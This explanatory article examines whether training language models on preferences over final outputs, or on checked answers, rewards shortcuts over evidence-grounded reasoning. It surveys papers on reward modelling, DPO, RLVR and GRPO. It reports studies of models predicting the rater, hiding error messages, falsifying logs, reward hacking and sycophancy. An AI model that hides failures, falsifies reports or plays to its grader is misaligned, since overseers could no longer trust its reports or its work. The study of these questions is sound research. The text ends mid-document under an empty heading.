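# How preference optimization on final outputs can reward shortcuts over grounded reasoning

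## Final-answer preferences, shortcuts and grounded answers

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of its finished answers. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining), and developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Preference optimization normally comes next. People or other models compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely.

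These judgements cover what the model wrote but not how it got there, such as whether a summary drew on the document or on general knowledge of the subject. If an easier method produces answers that raters like just as well, training may strengthen that method, and the model may come to rely less on the evidence in the prompt even as its scores keep rising. But bad methods often produce bad answers, and training may discourage them for that reason alone.

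### How comparisons train a model

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 40 contractors. Each contractor scored four to nine responses per prompt from 1 to 7 and then ranked them, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data. A full ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Their instructions prioritized helpfulness when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

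Many datasets now use a model as the rater. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compares four open preference datasets. GPT-4 judged the pairs in UltraFeedback (61,000) and GPT-4o judged those in the Tülu 3 mixture (270,000), while people judged HelpSteer2 (7,000) and HelpSteer3 (22,000). Developers often have the model judge each pair more than once to make its verdicts more consistent. For *OpenGenAlign* (2025), OpenAI's o3 compared each pair on four criteria, and the majority of three judgements decided the label. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had one of its earlier models judge each pair four times in shuffled order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear margin. DeepSeek's helpfulness score covered only the final summary that a user reads, not the reasoning before it.

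To turn such labels into a training signal, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it gives every item a hidden strength and treats each observed choice as a noisy reflection of the two strengths. Write $r(x,y)$ for the strength, or reward, of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

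$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference in reward counts. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Nobody observes $r$ directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. This is typically a language model with an added output layer that produces one number. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs, which widens the gap in favour of the chosen response. The language model then goes through reinforcement learning: it generates responses, the reward model scores them, and updates raise the probability of high-scoring ones. The objective is

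$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which training starts. The KL term measures how much the two models' output distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

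Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

in which $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which trains the language model on the pairs directly:

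$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

### Rewards from a checked answer

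Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gave a reward of 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its training set had about 30,000 prompts, half mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. For the mathematics problems, the program extracted the final answer from the response and compared it with the known solution.

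A preference is a relative opinion, so a persuasive wrong answer can be chosen over a clumsy correct one, and one response may still be chosen when both are wrong. Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, so persuasiveness doesn't raise the score as long as the program checks correctly. RLVR applies to fewer tasks, however, since few requests for advice or a summary have an answer that a program can match. DeepSeek combined the two methods. It used checked answers for mathematics, code and logic, and avoided learned reward models there because large-scale training finds ways to exploit them. It used learned reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, after longer runs had led to reward hacking, in which scores rise without the quality they are supposed to measure.

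Both are outcome-only signals, meaning they depend on the finished output, or on the final answer within it, and not on the steps that led there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that an outcome reward does not show which reasoning step caused success or failure. A rater may weigh reasoning written in the response, but that reasoning is also output, and a model can write a plausible explanation for an answer it reached some other way.

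### One chart question, two routes

The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, which measures how well people read charts, contains a line chart of oil prices. One question asks for the price range of a barrel in 2015 and offers four options, of which the fourth, \$37.04 to \$60.95, is correct. Suppose two responses contain only that option, but the model found the lowest and highest points of the line for one and ignored the chart and guessed from the wording for the other.

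The first response is a grounded answer, meaning that the model reached it from the evidence supplied and would change it if that evidence changed in a relevant way. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea by redrawing charts with new data and checking whether a model's answer changes with them. The guess comes from a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its standard meaning, a decision rule that does well on ordinary benchmarks and fails under harder conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture, because position predicted shape in every training image. For models trained on rewards, a shortcut is a way of earning reward by using a cue correlated with good answers instead of the evidence that makes them good.

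The guess about oil is a real case from *See or Recall* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025), which put the question to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 30 times in each of several versions. The model was right 67% of the time with the chart and the full wording, and 97% of the time when the chart was removed. It still scored 90% when the mention of oil and the year were also removed, leaving only a question about a range and the four options. Its stated reason was that the fourth option joins the ranges in the second and third.

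An outcome-only signal cannot distinguish the two responses. A reward model computes its score from the prompt and the response text, which are identical here, so both responses get the same score and Bradley-Terry gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If someone entered the two as a DPO pair, the terms for the chosen and rejected responses would cancel, and the pair would provide no training signal. An RLVR program would find the fourth option in both responses and give each a reward of 10. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes the same problem in models that answer questions about sound recordings, where careful acoustic analysis gets the same reward as a lucky guess.

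*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) sorted a model's solutions to mathematics and coding problems by whether the reasoning was valid and whether the answer was correct. Solutions that reached the correct answer through invalid reasoning received rewards comparable to those of sound solutions, and solutions with valid reasoning but a wrong answer scored about as low as those that got both wrong. The rewards tested included two models built to score individual steps.

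Training favours the route that is right more often, even when correct answers from both routes earn the same score. In the exact solution above, training multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that depends only on its reward. Suppose a model writes out its route before answering and takes each route half the time. As a rough stand-in, assume it is right 67% of the time from the chart and 97% from the wording, as GPT-4o was with and without the picture. Strong training removes nearly all the wrong answers, and about 59% of the remaining correct answers come from the wording. If the chart had been the more reliable route, the same arithmetic would have favoured reading it. Much of the dispute therefore depends on which route succeeds more often on the training questions.

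Benchmarks vary widely in how often their questions require the image. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o needed the image to answer correctly on 68.5% of the questions in ChartQA, a large chart benchmark, but on only 21.2% in another benchmark, VILA. In *MIRAGE* (2026), newer frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on visual benchmarks when given no image. These results show that a shortcut is available but, as Li and colleagues point out, do not prove that a model takes it when the image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats a comparison of answers with and without the image as a proxy, because the output alone does not reveal how the model reached it.

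Grounding also differs from correctness. A model can misread a chart and give a grounded but wrong answer. Models can also give correct answers that rest on wrong facts, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* when they had models write down the visual facts behind their answers.

### What "systematically" requires

One model guessing one oil price is weak evidence about training in general. To be testable, the claim that preference optimization systematically reinforces shortcuts must mean that training causes a drift toward shortcuts that recurs across tasks.

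A shortcut that recurs in one task may be rare in another. When Jiang and colleagues changed the data behind the charts, GPT-5.4's score fell only from 92.7% to 91.6% on ChartQA, but from 70.4% to 55.4% on the harder ChartMuseum. Some of that loss may be ordinary misreading. The number of possible answers also matters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models very rarely reached a correct mathematics answer through invalid reasoning, but often gave a flawed critique while picking the better of two responses, a choice that random guessing gets right half the time.

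Causation is harder to establish because a model may have learned its shortcuts in pretraining. GPT-4o presumably learned about oil prices before anyone rated its answers. Pretraining also affects reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different base models differed in their value preferences, and in one comparison, training on 100,000 preference pairs did not eliminate the difference.

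The cleanest available way to separate what a model inherits from what later training stages add is to compare saved copies of it after each stage. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, compared copies of the open model Olmo 3 7B on prompts that ask for an arbitrary choice, such as a random butterfly. The share of prompts on which the model kept repeating one answer was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after RLVR. Nearly all of the increase came from repeated answers tied to a particular phrasing, while those that persisted when the question came in a different scenario hardly increased after pretraining. Repeating "Monarch" is not, however, a shortcut in the sense above.

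*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the training method from that of the data. It compares two versions of a larger Olmo model that both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR but used different preference pairs. In the version whose pairs ranked chat responses, a bias towards predicting that a coin flip will select a harmless task over a harmful one appeared at the DPO stage. The bias never appeared in the version whose pairs set a strong reasoner's output against a weak one's, so the method alone did not produce it. A bias in the preference labels also does not always carry over to the model. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the judge behind the Tülu 3 mixture slightly favoured responses containing the phrase "rather than", but in a small test the Tülu 3 model used the phrase no more after DPO and RLVR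 than after SFT.

There are three competing views of how final-answer rewards affect reasoning. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) blames the reward signal. If every path to the right answer earns the same reward, it is optimal to guess first and justify afterwards, so a fix would have to reward the reasoning itself, as process supervision does. Others blame the data and the raters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already warned that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process. On this view, better raters, or counterfactual pairs that differ in one relevant fact, could repair much of the damage. The third view is that rewarding checked outcomes is enough. Its best-known example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was rewarded only for correct answers and tidy formatting. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and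 during training it began to check and revise its own work.

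## The argument that preferences over final outputs favour shortcuts

When no program can check an answer, training relies on raters, who choose the answer that looks better to them. The case against training on final answers is that if training rewards answers for looking good, and a shortcut produces such answers with less effort than reasoning from the evidence, then training should strengthen the shortcut. Researchers have proved some parts of this argument, but other parts are assumptions that hold only on some tasks.

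### Learning to predict the rater

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave an influential version of the argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge a plan by its predicted video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake could look as good as one that keeps it safe.

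The predictor must represent the swap internally, or it could not predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People supply the training answers for simple cases in which they can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases. A "direct translator" puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and outputs that. The two agree when people judge correctly and disagree when the video would fool a person. The translator's answers are grounded in what happened to the diamond, while the simulator's would stay the same if someone swapped the diamond without changing the video.

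Because people write the training answers, their mistakes favour the simulator, which copies them, while the translator is penalised for answering correctly. This step is solid as long as the mistakes are predictable, since no reporter can learn to copy random slips. If people never make mistakes on the training cases, both reporters get the same score, and Christiano and colleagues conclude only that it is "not obvious" which one training would find.

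Christiano and colleagues then ask whether an added penalty could break the tie in favour of the translator. A penalty on complexity favours the translator only while its mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones is simpler than the simulator's whole model of how people reason. That mapping grows as the predictor's model of the world becomes larger and stranger, but the model of human reasoning does not. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although they found it more hopeful because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. The Alignment Research Center, which produced the original report, later discussed proposed solutions in *ELK prize results*. That discussion also considers cases in which the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator.

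Christiano and colleagues reason about the worst case, so they reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it would produce the simulator. Their argument therefore shows that training on human judgement can select a model that predicts the rater, but not how often this happens.

There is some recent evidence that models do move in this direction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of a model that held opposite beliefs about whether their grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. These beliefs made little difference in a copy saved early in reinforcement learning, but in a late copy they had a much larger effect on how often the model broke an explicit promise or falsified a log. The experiment measured honesty, not the use of evidence, but it suggests that a model's beliefs about its grader can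 affect its behaviour more as training goes on.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a setting where a model does some work and the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. The rater uses that part to form a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the work with the higher expected value under that belief. They also assume that the same work always produces the same view. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons, standard training learns a reward equal to how good the work looks to the rater. The optimal model then maximises this apparent value rather than the true value. Their analysis also covers DPO.

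Write $G(s)$ for the true value of a piece of work $s$, and $G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)$ for the value the rater expects from what they can see. The overestimation error and the underestimation error are

$$E^{+}(s)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big),\qquad E^{-}(s)=\max\big(0,\;G(s)-G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)\big).$$

If the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, then according to Theorem 4.5 it has at least one of two faults compared with the truly best behaviour. It may lead the rater to overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or to underestimate it less at a cost in true value, which they call overjustification. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

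The proof uses the fact that, averaged over everything a model does, overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent value minus true value. The best-looking behaviour looks at least as good as the truly best one but has less true value, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. It must therefore involve more overestimation than the truly best behaviour, less underestimation, or both.

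As an example, suppose an assistant summarises a long document and the rater reads only the summary. The values here are invented:

| How the assistant works | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, writes a short summary | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads everything, adds a page reference to every sentence | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the opening pages, writes a fluent summary | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

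Training selects the fluent summary of the opening pages, a case of deceptive inflation. Suppose the rater then becomes suspicious of fluent summaries and values them at 6. Training now selects the summary crowded with page references, which reassure the rater but lower the summary's true value by half a point. This is overjustification rather than a shortcut, because the assistant read the whole document. The theorem therefore does not show that training favours shortcuts. A trusting rater encourages them, but a sceptical one may get grounded work with too much documentation.

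Lang and colleagues found the same dependence on trust in a small simulation of an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. When the log contains nothing about an installation, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, hiding is optimal. The simulated agent switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

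The theorem also describes only what goes wrong if the best-looking behaviour is not the best, without showing that this happens. It cannot happen if the rater is perfectly rational and knows exactly how the model tends to behave, because the rater would then be right on average and apparent and true value would coincide. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. Training also does not select for misleading behaviour as such. In one of their examples, the best-looking action was also the best, even though it looked better than it was.

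Another of their examples is more troubling, because no choice of labels makes the best behaviour the clear winner. They present it abstractly, but it fits an assistant answering a question about a document. The assistant can search the document, guess, or always reply that it found nothing. Searching is best, but occasionally it also ends in "found nothing". Guessing always produces an answer, and the rater cannot tell a guessed answer from one the assistant found. If the labels favour answers, guessing therefore does better than searching. If they favour "found nothing", the assistant does best by always replying that.

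How much this matters in practice depends on what raters believe. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which researchers changed people's preferences by priming them with different beliefs about an agent's abilities. One possible fix is to model those beliefs and correct for them during training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases and reached the truly best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea further but acknowledges that nobody can model a person's beliefs precisely.

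### What happens to answers that look alike

The theorem compares behaviours with different apparent values. Often, though, a grounded answer and a shortcut answer look equally good, and it is tempting to assume that training must then drift toward the shortcut. The exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO gives a different result. For two responses to the same prompt, it implies

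$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio does not change. A reference model that gives the grounded answer twice as often as an equally convincing shortcut will still do so after training. The rater's inability to tell them apart does not, on its own, favour either one.

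Groundedness can still change, because training moves probability from responses with one look to responses with another. Suppose answers to some prompt are either confident or hedged, and every answer with the same look gets the same reward. Let $c$ be the share of confident answers before training and $c'$ the share afterwards. Let $g_c$ and $g_h$ be the grounded shares of the confident and hedged answers, which training leaves alone. The overall change in groundedness is

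$$(c'-c)\,(g_c-g_h).$$

If raters reward confidence, $c'$ is larger than $c$. Groundedness then falls only if confident answers are less often grounded than hedged ones.

To put numbers on this, let confident answers make up 40% of the reference model's outputs and earn one point more than hedged ones, with $\beta$ at 0.5. Training multiplies the weight of each confident answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, relative to a hedged one. The weights become $0.4\times7.39=2.96$ for confident answers and 0.6 for hedged ones, so confident answers rise to about 83% of the total. What this does to groundedness depends entirely on where the grounded answers were to begin with:

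| Grounded share of confident answers | Grounded share of hedged answers | Overall before training | Overall after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 68% | about 55% |
| 80% | 50% | 62% | about 75% |

The raters and the reward are the same in both rows, and in neither can the raters see which answers are grounded. Yet training seriously reduces groundedness in the first row and increases it in the second. However strong the training, groundedness in the first row cannot fall below 50%, because half of the confident answers are grounded. Training could remove grounded answers altogether only if every answer with the highest-scoring appearance were a shortcut.

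Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*: training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates positively with the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference model's responses. In the first row of the table, shortcut answers have an average weight of about 5.0 and grounded answers about 2.9, so training makes shortcuts more common. The size of the shift also depends on how mixed the reference model's behaviour is. If the model almost never uses the shortcut on a prompt, training usually has little to amplify.

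Their main subject is sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they produced 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. The reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, which counts against a general claim that learned rewards favour the worse answer. Even so, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its SFT version.

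The direction can also reverse as training gets stronger, because the exponential gives extra weight to extreme scores. Suppose every grounded answer scores 1, while 90% of shortcut answers score 0 and 10% score 3. Grounded answers score higher on average, and training with $\beta$ at 2 makes them more common. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 strengthens training and gives the few shortcuts that score 3 enough weight to make shortcuts more common instead. A short or gentle training run may therefore give false reassurance.

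### What the exact solution leaves out

The proofs of these results assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization, as Shapira and colleagues note. A real network also uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that raises reward on one prompt can spread a shortcut to prompts where it doesn't raise reward.

A second gap concerns routes that leave no trace in the text. The exact solution gives each text a probability, so if a model can produce the same text by reading a chart or by guessing from the wording, the solution fixes how often the text appears but not which route produces it. The finding that ratios stay the same covers only differences that appear in the output, for example in written reasoning that the rater does not read. When the routes differ only inside the network, the objective does not favour either one, and which one the model uses depends on the details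 of the learning process.

The ratios also stay the same only because of the KL penalty. Without it, any mixture of equally rewarded answers is optimal, including one with no grounded answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single outcome to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses verifiable rewards from a checker that makes errors, and finds that training ends in all good or all bad solutions without the penalty but settles on a mixture with it. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* that several recent methods drop the penalty. The reassuring result about equal rewards may therefore not apply to those methods.

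### Are shortcuts learned first?

When rewards do not distinguish between two ways of reaching an answer, a model may learn the easier one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a theory on this idea in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*. They divide a problem's content into a causal feature $C$, which is the logic that determines the answer, and a shortcut feature $S$, such as a familiar phrase that predicts the answer only in the training data. They assume that $C$ does not help predict the reward once $S$ is known, and that a model needs far fewer examples to learn $S$ than to learn $C$.

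Their first theorem states that outcome-only training then has a solution that relies on the shortcut, earns nearly full reward and contains no information about $C$ beyond what $S$ provides. The existence of this solution follows almost directly from the assumption about the reward. The proof that training reaches it relies on the premise that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps, favours whatever is easier to learn. Chen and colleagues give reasons for this premise but do not derive it.

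Both assumptions are also more demanding than they may seem. The first requires the shortcut to work about as well as real reasoning on the training questions. GPT-4o's guess about oil prices met that condition, but guessing would not have worked as well on most ChartQA questions, because GPT-4o needed the image to answer them.

Chen and colleagues define ease of learning for a network that starts from random weights. Preference training starts from a model that has already learned many shortcuts and a good deal of reasoning, so what matters is which of these it can most easily use more often. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result is weaker when the shortcut is hard to learn or the reasoning is simple. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator is an example of a shortcut that is hard to learn, because it needs a detailed model of human reasoning. A model is more likely to begin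 with a crude cue, such as a confident tone, that predicts the rater's choice fairly well.

Their second theorem concerns a model that already relies on the shortcut. Let $\eta$ be the share of problem types on which the shortcut agrees with the correct logic, and $\delta$ the minimum average loss on the others. The model's expected loss on a broad test is then at least $(1-\eta)\,\delta$, regardless of the size of the training set. If the shortcut works on 70% of problem types, a million more examples from that 70% would not lower this bound. Examples on which the shortcut fails would help, but they would also break the assumption that made the shortcut attractive. The theorem is therefore as much an argument for more varied data as a criticism of outcome rewards.

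The third theorem is that process rewards, which reward every step, rule out the shortcut if a model that uses it cannot write steps that pass a checker. This is true but adds very little to its premise. A model may well guess an answer and then write plausible steps toward it, so the theorem's usefulness depends on whether the checker catches this. Chen and colleagues argue that an imperfect checker can still work as long as the errors it misses are not the ones the model's shortcuts produce.

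Chen and colleagues tested the theory on 472 mathematics problems, each in its original form and in a version with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. The shortcut is to apply the usual rule from memory. With outcome supervision, the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 scored 79.2% on the originals and 43.6% on the changed versions. With process supervision, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. Two other small models showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to detect which operation a problem required. The classifiers did little better than chance on the outcome-trained model and much better on the later layers of the process-trained model, although this result comes from a single run per model.

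The difference between the two kinds of training is large, but outcome rewards may not have caused the weakness, because every model learns the usual order of operations in pretraining. The comparison has no scores for the models before either kind of training, so it cannot show whether outcome rewards strengthened this habit or only failed to remove it.

Sanyal and colleagues looked at the learning process more directly. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually requires a model to write its thinking between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They relaxed this rule so that a response could mix thinking and answer blocks, or skip the thinking blocks, and still earn the same format reward. In the prompt, they told the model it could think whenever it felt the need. In every run, across models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and three training algorithms, the model ended up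 writing only an answer block.

This usually hurt accuracy. Models that had to think first were more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where Gemma-3 12B scored 94.6% with required thinking and 86.4% without. A correct answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 5, so a gap of that size on the training problems would lower the reward by about 0.66 points per question. Thinking first was still allowed and would have earned the full format reward. Unless the KL penalty made up the difference, the model ended up with less reward than it could have had, which the exact solution does not predict. This is the best support here for the view that training finds the easy route first and may then stay there. But part of the result may have a simpler explanation, because a format with more tags offers more chances to make a mistake,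 and a badly formatted response lost 4 points.

A missing thinking block is also poor evidence that the models had stopped reasoning. Sanyal and colleagues print three answer-only responses. Two work through the problem inside the answer block, and the third gives only a number, 10, where the correct answer was 13. Responses did get shorter in the runs for which the paper plots length, so some reasoning probably disappeared. But a model can skip written reasoning and still use the evidence in the question.

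In a further experiment, they made three formats mutually exclusive and gave each the same reward, and every run converged on the easiest, which required only that the response end with a boxed answer. Because that format allowed any amount of reasoning beforehand, the result shows a preference for simple formatting and not for shallow reasoning. When they varied the KL penalty, the model found the short, high-reward format under the weaker penalty but stayed closer to its starting point and received less reward under the stronger one.

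Sanyal and colleagues nested the three formats, so that a response in the hardest one also satisfied the other two, and set larger rewards for the harder formats (1, 2 and 4 points). The models still learned the easiest format first and made little progress on the others for the first 150 to 200 steps. The larger rewards changed learning only after that, when the rewards the models earned for the medium and hard formats rose together.

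## The argument that outcome rewards can select sound reasoning

Defenders of outcome rewards point out that careful reasoning usually gets more answers right than guessing does. If training rewards only right answers, a model that sometimes reasons and sometimes guesses will receive more reward when it reasons. Reasoning should then become more common, even though nobody inspects the steps. On this view, shortcuts persist only because they produce right answers too often on the training questions.

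### The break-even point

Suppose a model can answer a set of questions in two ways. It can reason from the evidence, which gives the right answer on 70% of the questions, or follow a cue in the wording, which gives the right answer on 80%. Rewarding right answers favours the cue. If developers rebalance the data so that the cue is right on 50%, the same reward favours reasoning, although the model reasons no better than before. The reward favours neither method when the cue is right on 70%.

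Not every question contributes to this pressure. If the two methods succeed independently of each other, the questions divide up as follows:

| Training data | Both right | Only reasoning right | Only the cue right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (cue right on 80%) | 56% | 14% | 24% | 6% |
| Rebalanced (cue right on 50%) | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% |

The reward can favour either reasoning or following the cue only on questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. Following the cue gets more of these questions right in the original data, while reasoning gets more right in the rebalanced data.

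A fairly small change to the data can remove the cue's advantage. Suppose developers add questions on which the cue always fails and reasoning is still right 70% of the time. With one new question for every seven old ones, the cue is right only as often as reasoning. These averages are only a guide, though, because a model that learns to recognise the new questions can keep using the cue on the old ones.

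When rewards depend only on the final answer, training methods that compare responses to the same prompt don't favor sound reasoning over a lucky guess if both reach the right answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, samples a group of responses to one prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. A careful derivation and a lucky guess among the six both get 0.58. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, however bad the reasoning was. DPO has the same limitation when developers pair right answers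 only with wrong ones, because training never compares two right answers.

The argument also assumes that the checker is accurate. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming tasks whose tests sometimes passed programs that a stricter set of tests rejected. Such programs made up 8.82% of the rewarded attempts, and an audit confirmed that about half of them were wrong. Training therefore rewarded some wrong programs, but the paper describes this as selection rather than learning, so it is not evidence that training taught the model to fool the tests.

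### When the model reasons badly to begin with

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, turn the selection argument into an exact condition. They treat a chain of reasoning as a series of choices among skills that the model already has. For each choice, they define the task-advantage ratio

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{the model makes this choice})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{it makes another choice})}.$$

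The expected update is proportional to $1-1/\rho$, so training reinforces a choice only if it makes a right final answer more likely. In the break-even example, $\rho$ for reasoning is $0.7/0.8=0.875$ on the original data and $0.7/0.5=1.4$ on the rebalanced data. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training converges on the correct chain if, at every step, $\rho$ is above 1 by some fixed margin for the correct choice and below 1 for every wrong choice. The number of updates needed grows with the square of the chain's length.

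They argue that ordinary reasoning problems tend to meet this condition, because a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer without ruling it out. But the condition can fail even when the sound method always gives the right answer. In their counterexample, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1 and 1 is right for both prompts, writing 2 and 2 is right only if the prompt was 1, and a mixed pair is always wrong.

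Let $p$ be the model's initial probability of writing 1 at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds when it writes 1 again, which has probability $p$. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds when it writes 2 again and the prompt is 1, which has probability $(1-p)/2$. These probabilities are equal when $p=1/3$. A model that starts below one third therefore learns to write 2 twice and ends up right half the time, even though writing 1 twice would always be right.

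The 70% in the break-even example must therefore be this particular model's success rate when it tries to reason. A weak model may abandon a good method because it cannot yet finish it. The proof leaves out the KL penalty.

Short problems can help a weak model learn to reason from outcome rewards. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle in which a model sees the links of two separate chains and must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. The paper proves that a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) rewarded only for its final answer learns to follow the chain link by link, provided enough training examples start near the end of a chain. Without such examples, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

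The proof is good evidence that outcome rewards can produce step-by-step reasoning, but the puzzle has no successful shortcut. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, a transformer of fixed depth cannot reliably solve the puzzle in a single step. The rival methods they consider move back and forth along the correct chain before reaching its end, so those methods also use the evidence.

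### Checking the reasoning behind right answers

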